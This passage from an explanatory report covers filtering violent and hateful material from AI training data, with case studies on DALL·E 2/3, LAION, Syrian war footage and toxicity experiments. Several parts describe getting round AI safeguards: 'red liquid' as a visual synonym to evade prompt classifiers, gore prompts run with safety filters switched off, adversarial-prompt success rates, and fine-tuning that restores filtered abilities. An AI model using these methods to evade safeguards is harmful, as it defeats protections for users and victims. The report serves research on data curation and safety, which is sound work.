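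A general-purpose model will be less affected, because historical text makes up a small part of its data and the old-fashioned style helps the model distinguish it from modern text. A date label in front of each document might help further, though the metadata-conditioning experiments described earlier didn't test dates.

### False alarms on clinical text

Unlike a polite editorial, a clinical case report of a stabbing is full of violent detail but takes no position on it, because surgeons don't need to be told that stabbing is wrong. A filter for violent words will flag the report, and a filter for condemnation won't find any.

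*When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, a 2026 benchmark, measures how often guardrail models block harmless medical questions put to a chatbot. Two guardrail models, Llama Guard and Google's equivalent, ShieldGemma, each blocked more than 98% of harmful queries. Llama Guard also blocked 64 harmless clinical queries, or 6.4%, while ShieldGemma blocked 1.3%. Users' questions are shorter than case reports and worded differently, so the rates for clinical documents could be higher or lower. The benchmark's rates also can't be applied to photographs of wounds or operations.

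Even rates this low would cause large losses in a medical corpus. Suppose a million passages from medical journals include 100 harmful ones, and a filter performs on the million passages as these two filters did on queries.

| Error rates taken from | Harmful passages removed | Harmless passages removed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 98 | 64,000 | 0.15% |
| ShieldGemma | 98 | 13,000 | 0.75% |

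The false alarms could also be concentrated in a few subjects. If 100,000 of the journal passages concern injuries and all the false alarms fall on those, the filter with Llama Guard's rates would remove almost two thirds of them. A developer should therefore measure false alarms separately for trauma, forensic medicine and other subjects where violent words are routine.

For a journal with a good record, it makes more sense to admit everything and have someone with clinical training read a sample. Curators can then use the filter mainly on sources where medical language is less trustworthy, such as a gallery of autopsy photographs with a few Latin terms in the captions.

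Old medical journals need more careful review than new ones. A nineteenth-century surgeon who describes operating on enslaved people without their consent may write in the same calm voice as a modern one. The passage has historical value, but a curator who exempts all medical writing from review would treat it like an account of ordinary surgery.

### What happened to footage of the Syrian war

Human-rights groups have documented automated filters removing records of war from platforms such as YouTube, where moderation is meant to control what viewers see. Nobody has published a comparable count of records filtered out of training data.

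The Syrian Archive collects and preserves videos of abuses in conflict zones, many of them from YouTube. The digital-rights organisation EFF reports in *Documentation of War Crimes Disappeared by Automated Tools* that the International Criminal Court used videos the group had found, showing crimes in Libya, to support an arrest warrant. EFF also describes such groups' ongoing struggle with YouTube's software for detecting extremist content.

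An AFP report from March 2021, carried by SpaceWar, says that the Syrian Archive had helped restore more than 650,000 videos that YouTube had removed since 2017, and that these were a fraction of the total. According to the Social Science Research Council, the group's founder, Hadi Al Khatib, has claimed that YouTube removed over 200,000 videos of the Syrian government's bombings alone. These counts come from an interested party, and nobody can calculate an error rate from them without knowing how many conflict videos YouTube left up. The software has also changed since then. Still, the 650,000 restored videos suggest that YouTube made more than a few mistakes.

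Jeff Deutch, a researcher at the archive, told a reporter that documentation and extremist material are "too often indistinguishable" to the software, according to Sight Magazine. An armed group may post a film of a killing to celebrate it, and a witness may repost the same film to identify the killers. Only the source and the surrounding words differ, as with the photograph of the baker's arm, so a training filter that scores the frames alone will also fail to tell the two posts apart.

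The pandemic showed how much human reviewers had been contributing. In March 2020, YouTube, Facebook and Twitter emptied their offices and relied more on software (Taipei Times, 2020). YouTube acknowledged that this led it to remove more content that might not break its rules, according to TRT World. This is a reason to have a person review flagged items from known archives before deleting them from a training corpus.

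The Columbia Journalism Review reports that YouTube has also removed whole accounts that documented the war. A developer does something similar when it blocklists a site because a classifier flagged many of its pages. An archive of atrocities will have a very high share of violent pages, so the developer can't tell it from a shock site by the number of flags.

Some videos disappeared again after YouTube had restored them, according to the student magazine Pi Media, which cites the Syrian Archive. A developer who filters a corpus again for each new model can repeat an error in the same way. Storing the reviewer's decision in the item's record, so that later filters apply it, would prevent that.

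Mistaken removals are also harder to catch in a training corpus than on a platform. People who upload a video can see when it has gone, and after a reporter asked about one journalist's missing videos, YouTube said it had deleted them in error and restored 17. Nobody outside an AI developer knows when it drops a page from its training corpus, so the developer has to check for such errors deliberately. Some material may also be lost before any training filter runs, because a crawler can't collect a video that the platform has already taken down.

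### Turning platform exceptions into written rules

Pi Media reports that Google and Meta responded to the outcry by pointing to exemptions for graphic material in the public interest. Platforms commonly make such exemptions for educational, documentary, scientific and artistic contexts. These exemptions are a good starting point for a curator's rules because they depend on an item's purpose.

The Syrian removals show that a written exception isn't enough. Software can apply one only if it has access to the context and people have labelled examples of what qualifies. The rule also has to depend on the document's content rather than its stated purpose, since anyone can write "for educational purposes" above a video of a beating. The table shows one way to adapt the four contexts to training data.

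| Context | What the page must contain | Qualifies | Doesn't qualify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Educational | An explanation that uses the violent material | A first-aid lesson built around the photograph of the baker's arm | The photograph with "educational" in the title and no lesson |
| Documentary | A date, place, source or account of events | The war archive's page on the shelling | A repost with a joke and no details |
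| Scientific | A diagnosis, method or finding | A surgical case report | An autopsy gallery with no findings |
| Artistic | Enough of the work to show what role the violence plays | A chapter in which a villain threatens his servant | A collection of killings cut from films |

An item that qualifies can still contain praise for violence, so the curator should record any such praise separately. The archive's propaganda poster qualifies only because of the curator's note, so it stops qualifying if software removes the note.

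This can happen during well-intentioned cleaning. Luo and colleagues removed library stamps, catalogue numbers and editorial credits from their corpus, and Levine and colleagues treat modern introductions and footnotes as contamination. Both choices were right for models meant to have no knowledge of later times. But a developer who reuses such a corpus for a general-purpose model would lose the modern commentary that explains or condemns the violence, and should recover it from the archive's records.

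## Filtering violent images

A curator's note can keep a violent photograph from being removed only if the filter uses the note. Many image filters use only the pixels and ignore the caption, the page and the web address, so they would treat all four copies of the photograph of the baker's arm the same way.

### What a picture shows without its words

An image can contain some of its own context. Surgical drapes around a wound suggest an operating theatre, a watermark may name a news agency, and a joke may be printed across the picture. But the image doesn't show who fired the shell or whether the victim survived. It also doesn't always show whether a wound is real, because a good make-up artist can produce one that looks real in a photograph.

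People who see only an image agree more about how violent it is than about what it promotes. Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, asked eight people to rate 1,500 AI-generated images for five kinds of harm, considering both how graphic each image was and what it seemed intended to promote. Agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance, was 0.85 for violence, 0.61 for hate speech and 0.62 for stereotypes. The researchers attribute the lower figures to coded symbols and cultural context. The gap may be smaller for ordinary photographs, because many of the violent images came from prompts that asked for extreme gore, which few people would disagree about.

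A classifier trained on pixels can therefore be expected to find violence reasonably well. It has much less to go on when judging stance.

### How OpenAI filtered the images for DALL·E 2

In 2022, OpenAI published an account of how it had removed graphic violence and sexual content from the training data for DALL·E 2, its image generator at the time. The models are long out of date, but the account covers each step:

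1. Write a specification of the images to remove.
2. Collect a few hundred positive and negative examples for each category and train a first classifier.
3. Have people label images that the classifier flags, to reduce false alarms.
4. Have people label images that resemble the ones it tends to miss, to improve recall.
5. Run the finished classifier on the whole dataset, with a threshold that favours recall over precision.

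Steps 3 and 4 are forms of active learning, in which the current classifier helps choose the images that people label next. For step 3, OpenAI set the threshold so low that the classifier flagged nearly every known positive, along with many harmless images. Labelling those harmless images trained the classifier not to flag similar ones.

Step 3 can't reveal a kind of violence that the classifier never flags. In step 4, OpenAI therefore trained hundreds of versions of the classifier on different parts of the labelled data and noted which violent or sexual images they tended to misclassify. It then searched the unlabelled images for those that looked most like the misclassified ones and sent them to human labellers.

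The search still has to start from a labelled image. If all the early examples of violence showed blood, a photograph of a hanging might resemble none of them, and the classifier could miss hangings in every round. A specification that lists different kinds of violence, with examples of each, would reduce this risk.

The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and OpenAI says that most of the removed images did not violate its content policy. OpenAI accepted this loss because it could teach the model more later, whereas making a model forget something is much harder.

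That is a good argument for removing images that nobody will want back. It is weaker for war photographs and for clinical images that a filter catches by mistake, since a developer can restore them only if somebody notices they are missing and can find them again. A developer who sets a threshold this low should at least keep a list of the removed images, with their sources and captions.

OpenAI had captions for all these images, but the filters didn't use them.

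### A side effect on pictures of people

To test the filters, OpenAI trained two versions of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, with identical settings, one on the unfiltered data and one on the filtered data. When prompted for explicit or graphic content, the version trained on filtered data generally produced less of it. OpenAI gave no figures for the reduction and didn't report violent content separately from sexual content.

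The filtered model's images of people were also more skewed toward men. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model drew more men than women, while the filtered model drew almost only men.

OpenAI suggested two causes. The original data may have shown women in sexualised contexts more often than men, so that even an accurate filter would remove more images of women. The classifiers may also have been biased. To check the effect of filtering, OpenAI counted words in the captions before and after. "Woman" had become 14% less frequent and "man" 6% less frequent, so the ratio of "woman" to "man" had fallen by about 8.5%.

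Both explanations seem to apply mainly to the sexual filter. A violence filter used alone would probably skew the data differently, for instance by removing more pictures of soldiers or of countries at war. OpenAI's test of counting caption words would also reveal this skew, and it took only a few minutes even for hundreds of millions of images. A curator could compare how often "soldier", "nurse", "Syria" and "Sweden" appear in captions before and after filtering.

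### Reweighting the images that remain

OpenAI tried to undo the skew by making some of the remaining images count for more in training. Let p(x) be the share of images of kind x in the unfiltered data and q(x) their share in the filtered data. To restore the original proportions, each image of that kind needs a weight w(x) such that

w(x) · q(x) = p(x), so w(x) = p(x) ÷ q(x)

In OpenAI's example, a dataset is half cats and half dogs, and a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs. Starting with 100 of each:

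| | Before | After filtering | p | q | Weight p ÷ q | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | 100 | 50 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 0.75 | 37.5 |
| Dogs | 100 | 25 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1.5 | 37.5 |

Each dog picture now counts twice as much as each cat picture. OpenAI describes this correction as doubling the training penalty for every dog picture, which has the same effect as showing each one twice.

Nobody has sorted a web dataset into kinds like these, so OpenAI estimated the ratio with another classifier. It drew images equally from the two datasets and trained the classifier to predict which dataset each image came from. With equal sampling, the ideal prediction is

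P(unfiltered | x) = p(x) ÷ (p(x) + q(x))

and P(filtered | x) is q(x) divided by the same sum. Dividing one by the other cancels the sum and leaves the weight:

w(x) = P(unfiltered | x) ÷ P(filtered | x)

If the classifier gives an image a 0.8 chance of coming from the unfiltered data, the weight is 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4. If the filters removed 5% of the dataset overall, a weight of 4 means they removed about 76% of images of that kind.

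This correction works only if the classifier is fairly crude. A perfect classifier would learn the filter's rule and recognise exactly which images had survived. Filtering increases every surviving image's share of the data by the same small factor, so all the weights would be 0.95 and the correction would have no effect. OpenAI used a simple linear classifier on top of a small CLIP model, which could recognise broad kinds of image but not identify which individual images the filter had kept.

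After OpenAI trained the filtered GLIDE model further with these weights, the model behaved much more like the unfiltered one on the biased prompts. The caption counts also improved.

| Word | Change after filtering | Change after reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| "woman" | −14% | −1% |
| "man" | −6% | +1% |

In its correction, OpenAI names "man" before "woman" but lists the old reductions in the opposite order, as 14% and 6%. The table is based on the assumption that OpenAI swapped the words by mistake and left the numbers in their original order.

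Reweighting a filtered dataset can restore how often a word appears in captions, but not the content of the images the filter removed. If a violence filter removes most photographs of bombed streets in Syria, reweighting can make the remaining pictures of Syrian food and landscapes count for more. The word "Syria" would then be as common as before, but the dataset would still contain few pictures of the war.

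Reweighting may also partly counteract a violence filter. It gives the most weight to surviving images that resemble the removed ones, and some of these will be violent images that the filter missed. OpenAI doesn't report checking for this. A developer could check by looking at a sample of the most heavily weighted images before training.

### Duplicates and the choice of caption

Violent photographs often spread widely, so a web dataset may contain many copies of one picture, which makes a model more likely to reproduce it. OpenAI found that early versions of DALL·E 2 sometimes copied training images, and that every copied image had near-duplicates in the data. It removed all but one image from each group of near-duplicates, which reduced the dataset by almost a quarter. A model trained on the smaller dataset copied no training images when OpenAI tested it with 50,000 training captions as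 prompts.

Deduplication is valuable for pictures of real victims, but it keeps only one copy of each picture, along with that copy's caption. If all four copies of the baker's photograph pass the violence filter and the software ignores captions when choosing among them, the model may learn the picture only with the shock site's joke as its caption. A curator who has recorded the sources can tell the software to prefer the copy from the archive or the surgical journal.

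### Looser and narrower filters for DALL·E 3

OpenAI extended the same method for its next image generator. According to the *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), the company relaxed its broad filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower ones for important sub-categories, such as graphic sexualisation and hateful imagery. The system card describes the change to the broad filters as lowering the threshold, but the change let more images into the dataset, so the score needed to remove an image must have risen.

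OpenAI says it loosened the broad filter to get more training data and to reduce the model's bias against generating images of women, which the sexual filter had removed disproportionately. Neither reason has much to do with violence. The card also doesn't name any kind of violence that got its own narrow filter, so it's unclear how much graphic violence the looser broad filter let in.

The company could use looser training filters partly because it had other safeguards. ChatGPT could refuse a request or rewrite it, a classifier and blocklists screened prompts, and another classifier could block a finished picture. A developer who releases a model for others to run on their own computers can't rely on such safeguards, because users can switch them off.

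To train its output classifier for sexual images, OpenAI first labelled generated pictures by whether their prompts were unsafe. Unsafe prompts sometimes produced harmless pictures, and these wrong labels made the classifier worse. Labelling web images in training data as violent because of their captions would cause the same problem.

The classifier also missed pictures in which only a small area was offensive. OpenAI made training examples by pasting part of a sexual image over 20% of a harmless one. It pasted pieces of harmless images in the same way, so that the classifier wouldn't just learn to spot the pasting. On a test of 64 difficult images, detection rose from 48% to 64%, and it reached 78% when the classifier scored three sections of each picture separately. The same method might help with violent images, such as a photograph of a crowded street with a body in one corner.

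### Halloween costumes and hateful captions in LAION

*LAION-5B* tags most of the potentially offensive images and lets users decide what to remove. One of its tools is Q16, a classifier built on CLIP to find a broad range of inappropriate images. Among the most frequent words in the captions of images Q16 tagged were words related to weapons, violence, terror and murder, along with many related to pornography. References to Halloween costumes, zombies, films, games, comics and art also appeared.

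The published word cloud doesn't show what fraction of the tagged images were costumes or film posters. Caption words are also only a rough guide to what an image shows, since "murder" may come from the title of a detective film. Still, the words suggest that Q16 responds to images that look violent, whether or not anybody was hurt.

Whether flagging a picture of a Halloween costume is a false alarm depends on what the developer is trying to prevent. Pictures of a convincing rubber wound can teach a model to draw wounds, so a developer trying to limit gore might want to remove them. If the concern is disrespect for real victims, costume pictures do little harm, and removing them would mean losing ordinary pictures of children's parties.

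The dataset's main "not safe for work" score can't replace Q16. The team trained the classifier that produces this score on five categories (neutral, drawing, porn, hentai and sexy), none of which concerns violence. A developer who filters on the score alone has no reason to expect it to remove photographs of the dead.

#### What the captions contained

In *Into the LAION's Den*, Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) examined captions instead of pictures. They took 3.2 million captions from LAION-400M and 12.8 million from the roughly 2 billion pairs in the English part of LAION-5B. They used a language classifier to score each caption for hateful, targeted and aggressive speech, then counted the captions that scored above 0.5 on any of the three.

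The rate was 0.298% in the smaller dataset and 0.344% in the larger one, a relative increase of about 15%. The researchers report 12% because they compare the highest plausible rate for the smaller dataset with the lowest for the larger. In a dataset of 2.3 billion pairs, 0.344% is about 8 million captions.

Size itself may not be the cause, because LAION's makers also lowered the minimum similarity score between image and caption from 0.30 to 0.28. The researchers suspect that the larger dataset drew on worse parts of the web. The result still shows that a developer who audits a small dataset can't assume a larger one built in nearly the same way will be as clean.

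The measure is a limited guide to violence. The classifier was designed to detect misogyny and racism, so it could easily miss a joke about an injured man's arm. It can also score a harmless joke as aggressive. *On Hate Scaling Laws for Data-Swamps* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the audit, lists a caption that jokingly urges a man to burn his trousers. The caption scored 0.517 for aggression, just enough to count as aggressive.

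The later version also tests how well filtering images removes hateful captions. About 6% of the images that LAION's "not safe for work" classifier flagged had captions that were probably hateful, compared with 0.24% of the images it passed. But if the classifier flags only about 3% of images, as it did across LAION-5B, removing them leaves more than half of the hateful captions in the dataset. Some of the remaining captions, including ones about sexual violence against women, accompanied inoffensive pictures.

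The pairs that a curator has to sort fall into four groups.

| | Sober caption | Mocking or hateful caption |
|---|---|---|
| Graphic picture | The archive's copy of the baker's photograph | The shock site's copy |
| Inoffensive picture | A portrait of the baker with his name | The same portrait with a joke about his arm |

A filter that uses only pixels removes the whole top row and misses the joke beside the portrait. A good caption filter removes the right-hand column, which is closer to what a curator concerned with stance wants. Birhane and colleagues recommend using both filters together. For violent material, removing every pair that either filter flags would still delete the archive's copy, so a high image score should prompt a check of the caption and source before anything is removed.

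The earlier version of the audit also compared models trained on the two datasets. Among models of the same type, those trained on the larger dataset associated Black women's faces with the label "criminal" twice as often, and Black men's faces five times as often. The datasets differ in far more than their hateful captions, so this comparison can't show which images or words caused the difference. The result is consistent with the skew that Girrbach and colleagues found in captions containing crime-related words.

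### Whom caption matching leaves out

Other filtering steps often change an image dataset more than the violence filter does. LAION started with about 50 billion images and discarded around 90% of them because CLIP scored the caption as a poor match for the picture. For DALL·E 2, the filters for violence and sex removed 5% of the images.

Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024), in *Who's in and who's out?*, studied what this kind of matching excludes. They applied it to 12.8 million pairs from CommonPool, a web collection built for research on filtering, and kept the 30% that matched best. Pairs that mentioned gay, lesbian, bisexual or transgender people were less likely to be kept than pairs that mentioned other identities. The filter kept 48% of pairs with English captions, and the next highest rates were mostly for other Western languages.

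The filter also widened the gap between the numbers of male and female faces. In a sample of about 11,000 pictures with one detectable face, software labelled 42.1% more faces male than female before filtering and 63.9% more afterwards. The filter was especially likely to remove images of older women and younger men. These labels come from a commercial face-recognition service that makes mistakes and recognises only two genders, though fewer female-labelled images also survived when the researchers used a second method. The researchers expect that the findings may extend to LAION, whose makers filtered it in a similar way, but they didn't test this.

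Pictures from American and British news sites passed the filter much more often than average. If the same pattern holds for war photographs, a model will learn about a foreign war mainly from pictures that English-language newspapers chose and captioned. A local photographer's picture of the same war, with a caption in Arabic, would be less likely to end up in the training data.

Caption matching could also favour bad framing. The archive's caption gives a date, a place and the photographer's name, none of which CLIP can easily match to the picture of an arm. A crude caption that names the blood and the wound might match better. Hong and colleagues didn't examine violent images, so a curator would have to test this by comparing match scores for the same photographs with different captions. If sober captions score lower, the archive's pictures need a lower minimum score or an exemption.

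### What open image models produced in 2026

In a recent study, Giakoumoglou and colleagues took captions from news photographs, had a language model rewrite them to ask for gore and other harmful content, and gave the rewritten captions to five image models that anyone can download. They switched off the external safety filters, so the images reflect what the models themselves could do. Two of the five were community versions advertised as able to make sexual images.

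| Model | Gore prompts that gave violent images | Sexual prompts that gave sexual images |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion XL | 74% | 32% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 98% | 36% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 94% | 66% |
| AbsoluteReality (community) | 84% | 54% |
| Juggernaut-XL (community) | 96% | 50% |

Overall, 89.2% of the images from gore prompts were violent, and raters called 46.8% extreme. Only 0.4% of the images from the original news captions were violent. Each percentage in the table comes from 50 images, so differences of ten points between models may be chance, but the gap between violence and sex is too large to be due to chance.

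The gap may exist because developers filter sexual images more strictly than violent ones. The researchers cite earlier work that found this imbalance in many safety filters, but they didn't examine how any of the five models' training data was filtered. The gap could also exist because violence is easier to draw. Lenient ratings can't explain the gap, because raters called only 4% of the images from gore prompts mildly violent.

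Raters judged 30.9% of FLUX.1-dev's harmful images clearly realistic, compared with 63.3% of its safe ones. They judged only 1.7% of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large's harmful images clearly realistic. These figures cover all the kinds of harm in the study, so they don't measure how realistic the gore was on its own.

#### Current moderation tools as filters

The researchers also tested three tools that a developer might use to find violent images. At a threshold of 0.5, the recall for violence was 37% for Google's ShieldGemma, 63% for Amazon Rekognition and 69% for OpenAI's moderation service. The last two had a precision of about 93%.

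DALL·E 2's filters were set in nearly the opposite way, to catch as much as possible even if that meant many false alarms. OpenAI's moderation service was very good at ranking violent images above harmless ones, so a lower threshold should raise its recall considerably. The tools may also do better on real photographs, which probably resemble their training data more than generated pictures do. But a dataset collected from today's web will contain generated images too.

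The high precision would not hold on a web dataset, because about a third of the test images were violent and a far smaller share of web images would be. Suppose one web image in 1,000 is graphically violent and OpenAI's service wrongly flags 0.3% of the rest, which is about the average rate at which it flagged images made from ordinary news captions. In a million images, it would find 686 of the 1,000 violent ones and wrongly flag about 3,000 others, for a precision of about 19%. Such low precision helps explain how most of the images removed for DALL·E 2 could have been acceptable.

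### Composing violence from harmless parts

A model might still be able to draw violence after a filter removed every violent image from its training data. Violent scenes are often made of ordinary things arranged in a particular way. The remaining images would include people lying down, kitchen knives and spilled red paint, and image generators are good at combining things that appeared separately in their training data.

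Early testers of DALL·E 3 found that they could avoid violent words by asking for "red liquid" when they wanted blood. OpenAI calls such phrases visual synonyms and treats them mainly as a weakness of the classifiers that check prompts. OpenAI had removed only the most explicit violence from the training data, which probably still included plenty of blood, so the example doesn't prove that the model had learned to draw blood from harmless pictures.

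The GLIDE comparison is a little more informative. The filtered model generally made less graphic content, but OpenAI didn't claim that it made none. The remaining graphic content could equally have come from composition or from violent images that the filter missed.

Filtering can remove an ability if it removes the subject thoroughly enough. *LAION-5B* reports that OpenAI's public versions of GLIDE, which were trained on data without people or hate symbols, could not generate people. The remaining data contained nothing the models could combine into a convincing person. Removing every picture of a person would also prevent most depictions of violence, but few developers would accept a model that can't generate people.

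Between these cases, the result probably depends on how much specific detail a picture needs. A model that has seen red paint and white shirts can presumably put a red stain on a shirt, but drawing the inside of a deep wound accurately should be much harder for a model that has never seen one. If so, a violence filter would reduce anatomical realism more than the ability to depict an attack. It would also make costumes and film stills more important, because they show detailed wounds without a real injury.

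No experiment described here tests that prediction directly. Researchers could train three small models, one on unfiltered data, one on data with real violence removed, and one on data with both real and staged violence removed. They could then prompt each model for bloody scenes, in plain words and in visual synonyms, and have doctors rate the accuracy of the wounds. They would also need to search the filtered data for violent images the filter missed. Otherwise they couldn't tell whether a model had composed a wound from other material or reproduced one it saw in training.

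Any such loss of ability is also easier to reverse in a model that people can download. Someone with suitable pictures can fine-tune it to depict the missing subject, as the makers of the two community models did to offer sexual images.

### The people who look at the pictures

Building an image filter requires people to look at violent pictures. OpenAI's first round of active learning reduced this exposure because the classifier's threshold was very low, so labellers saw mostly harmless images. The second round targeted violent and sexual images that the classifier had missed, so labellers presumably saw a higher proportion of them.

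Evaluation adds to the burden. The eight participants in Giakoumoglou and colleagues' study cast 6,000 votes. If they shared the work equally, each cast 750, about 260 of them on images judged violent. This was a small academic study, and a company that labels images for every new filter and model will need many more votes.

Checking the source first can spare people from seeing some violent images. A curator can exclude a known shock site by its address without anybody opening its pictures, and reviewers can often reject a hateful caption with the image hidden. A reviewer does have to look at a picture like the baker's photograph, and should see the caption and source beside it. Without them, the reviewer would see the injury but have no good basis for deciding whether to keep the photograph.

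## Removing, labelling or rewriting what the filters flag

When a filter or reviewer flags an item, the developer's simplest option is to delete it. The developer can also keep it and label it as harmful, insert a comment on it, or have a language model rewrite it.

Filters make so many mistakes that the choice between removing, labelling and rewriting what they flag affects a lot of legitimate text. Among the million FineWeb pages described in the section on sorting text, the stance classifier with a 16% false-alarm rate flagged 1,830 pages that promote hate or violence and 5,600 that only discuss them.

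| Treatment | Effect on the 1,830 promoting pages | Effect on the 5,600 discussing pages |
|---|---|---|
| Remove | The model never trains on them | The model loses accurate reporting |
| Label as harmful | The model learns them together with the label | The model learns to associate reporting with the label |
| Add a comment | The model learns them, and also learns a response | The text survives, with an unnecessary remark |
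| Rewrite | The model learns an explanation instead | The model learns a paraphrase, which may contain errors |

Adding a comment does the least damage to a wrongly flagged report, so a developer with an imprecise filter has some reason to prefer it. This does not show that comments or labels work as well as removal. The experiments described below measured toxic language, specialised knowledge or compliance with harmful requests, not how a model writes about injured people.

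### The cost of removing toxic text

The standard early evidence on removal comes from *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* by Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023). They trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on different versions of C4, after removing documents that Perspective scored above a toxicity threshold. For one version they instead used an inverse filter, which dropped the 8% of documents with the lowest toxicity scores. They then tested the models on questions unrelated to toxicity.

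| Documents removed | Data kept | Change in question-answering score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0 |
| Toxicity above 0.95 | 98% | +0.2% |
| Above 0.9 | 95% | −0.7% |
| Above 0.7 | 86% | −1.2% |
| Above 0.5 | 76% | −2.0% |
| Above 0.3 | 61% | −2.7% |
| The least toxic 8% | 92% | +1.7% |

The models trained on the most heavily filtered data produced the least toxic text but were also the worst at recognising toxicity. The researchers measured recognition after fine-tuning each model on labelled examples of hate speech and offensive stereotypes, so even that training didn't make up for what the models had missed in pretraining.

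Heavy filtering also leaves less data, and Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain some of the loss in question answering. The smaller dataset can't easily explain the last row, where the inverse filter removed more text than the 0.9 threshold did, yet the resulting model answered questions better and had the best toxicity recognition on every dataset.

Removing all the books from the Pile, a corpus assembled from 22 named sources, had a similar effect, reducing toxic output by 6.2% and recognition by 1.3%. Removing Wikipedia, which made up only about 2% of the data, raised toxic output by 4.2%.

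These were small models by current standards, and toxicity overlaps only partly with violence. But the trade-off matters for violent material because developers need models that recognise mockery of a victim to moderate comments, notice when a user is inviting cruelty, and sort the next training corpus. The stance classifiers described earlier, for example, were language models or trained on a language model's labels.

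### Adding 4chan to a clean corpus

Longpre and colleagues tested toxic output without the further training or control that most finished models go through after pretraining. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether toxic pretraining data makes those later steps more effective. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, on C4 plus posts from 4chan. They kept the amount of C4 the same and raised the 4chan share from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, so the total grew from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained each version twice.

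They then used steering, which changes a model's internal activity while it writes. They trained a simple classifier to find the direction in that activity that best separates toxic from harmless text, then pushed the activity away from toxicity in 30 of the model's 384 attention heads, the components that carry information between words. The table compares the clean model with the 10% version. Toxicity is scored from 0 to 100, and the last column gives the average training penalty on ordinary web text, where higher means worse general prediction.

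| 4chan share | Steering | Toxicity, Toxigen prompts | Toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | Penalty on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| 10% | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 0% | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| 10% | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 0% | Medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| 10% | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 0% | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

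Before steering, the model trained on 4chan data was more toxic than the clean model, but after steering it was less toxic at every strength. When 4chan made up more than 10% of the training data, toxicity after steering rose again but stayed below the clean model's.

Comparing rows with equal steering strength somewhat overstates the 4chan model's advantage, because steering also damaged its general writing more. With strong steering, the typical chance it gave to the correct next word fell from about 7% to 4%. Comparing the models at similar levels of damage is fairer. Medium steering damaged the 4chan model almost exactly as much as strong steering damaged the clean model. At those settings, the 4chan model is much less toxic on one set of prompts (8.2 against 19.8) and slightly more toxic on the other (14.3 against 13.3). Its advantage is clearest with weak steering, where it is less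 toxic on both sets than the clean model with medium steering, and its writing is less damaged.

The researchers' explanation concerns how a model stores concepts. A model has more concepts than dimensions to store them in, so the directions that represent them overlap. If vᵢ is the direction for concept i, with length 1, its entanglement is

Eᵢ = maxⱼ≠ᵢ |vᵢ · vⱼ|

Entanglement ranges from 0, when a concept has its own direction, to 1, when it shares a direction completely with another concept. In tiny artificial models, Li and colleagues found that a rare pattern became less entangled as they added examples of it. If toxicity is rare in a filtered corpus, its direction may overlap with those of harmless concepts, and pushing a model away from toxicity would then damage those concepts too.

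In the Olmo models, simple classifiers applied to each attention head detected toxicity about one percentage point more accurately on average with 25% 4chan data than with none. This fits the explanation but is an indirect test of it.

The 4chan data also helped other methods, to different degrees. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, reduced the Toxigen score to 38.9 for the clean model and 27.5 for the 10% model. Ordinary fine-tuning left the two models with similar scores (39.3 and 37.6). In an attack with 200 adversarial prompts, 38.5% succeeded against the strongly steered 4chan model and 46% against the strongly steered clean one, a difference that could be due to chance.

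The experiment is little help in deciding whether to leave a real corpus unfiltered. Mendu and colleagues labelled 0.3% of C4 as promoting hate or violence, and this experiment tested no mixture between 0% and 5%. The 4chan posts also shared a recognisable style, which may have made toxicity easier for the model to separate. A developer who releases a model for download can't make users keep the steering on, and users who turned it off would have the most toxic model in the table.

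### Where removal by subject works

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) makes the best case for deleting a whole subject. The researchers filtered out biology text that could help someone make a weapon, then pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the rest. The models lacked the dangerous knowledge and showed no loss in unrelated abilities. They also resisted attempts to restore that knowledge through up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of related text. Safeguards that developers add after pretraining usually fail much sooner.

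Removal suits this problem because the developer doesn't want the model to have the knowledge at all. Specialised knowledge of this kind appears in relatively few documents, and few users need it. The same reasoning applies to detailed instructions for building a bomb or injuring someone, since a warning around the text does little to stop a model from repeating it.

The argument for removing information about enhancing viruses doesn't carry over to mockery of the injured. A model without that information is safer, but a model that can't recognise cruelty is less useful and not obviously safer. Cruelty also requires no specialised knowledge. A model can learn insults from novels and wounds from surgical journals, and might combine them even if its training data included no shock sites.

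The filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in the prompt. With violent material, a user could paste in a thread from a shock site and ask the model to continue it.

#### Filtering single words

Deleting a whole document because of one passage wastes the rest. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping Capabilities with Token-Level Data Filtering*, used a classifier to flag individual tokens instead. In one version of the method, the model still reads a flagged token but incurs no penalty for failing to predict it:

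penalty = −Σₜ mₜ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here mₜ is 0 for a flagged token and 1 for every other token. The model can use the flagged tokens as context for what follows, but training doesn't teach it to write them.

The researchers used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous ability. Filtering tokens reduced medical ability as much as filtering documents did, but harmed other abilities less. Token filtering also worked better in larger models. The largest filtered models did about as well on medical text as ordinary models trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. The filtered models could still be trained to refuse medical questions, which suggests that removing knowledge needn't prevent a model from learning how to respond to a subject.

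The method seems to suit the newspaper story that quotes five of the shock site's jokes. A developer could set m to 0 for the jokes and leave it at 1 for the reporter's sentences. The model would then read each joke and learn to predict the condemnation after it. Nobody has tested this on mockery, and the classifier would have to find where each quotation starts and ends.

The medical results are also a warning, because a violence filter that flags surgical terms would remove some medical knowledge by accident.

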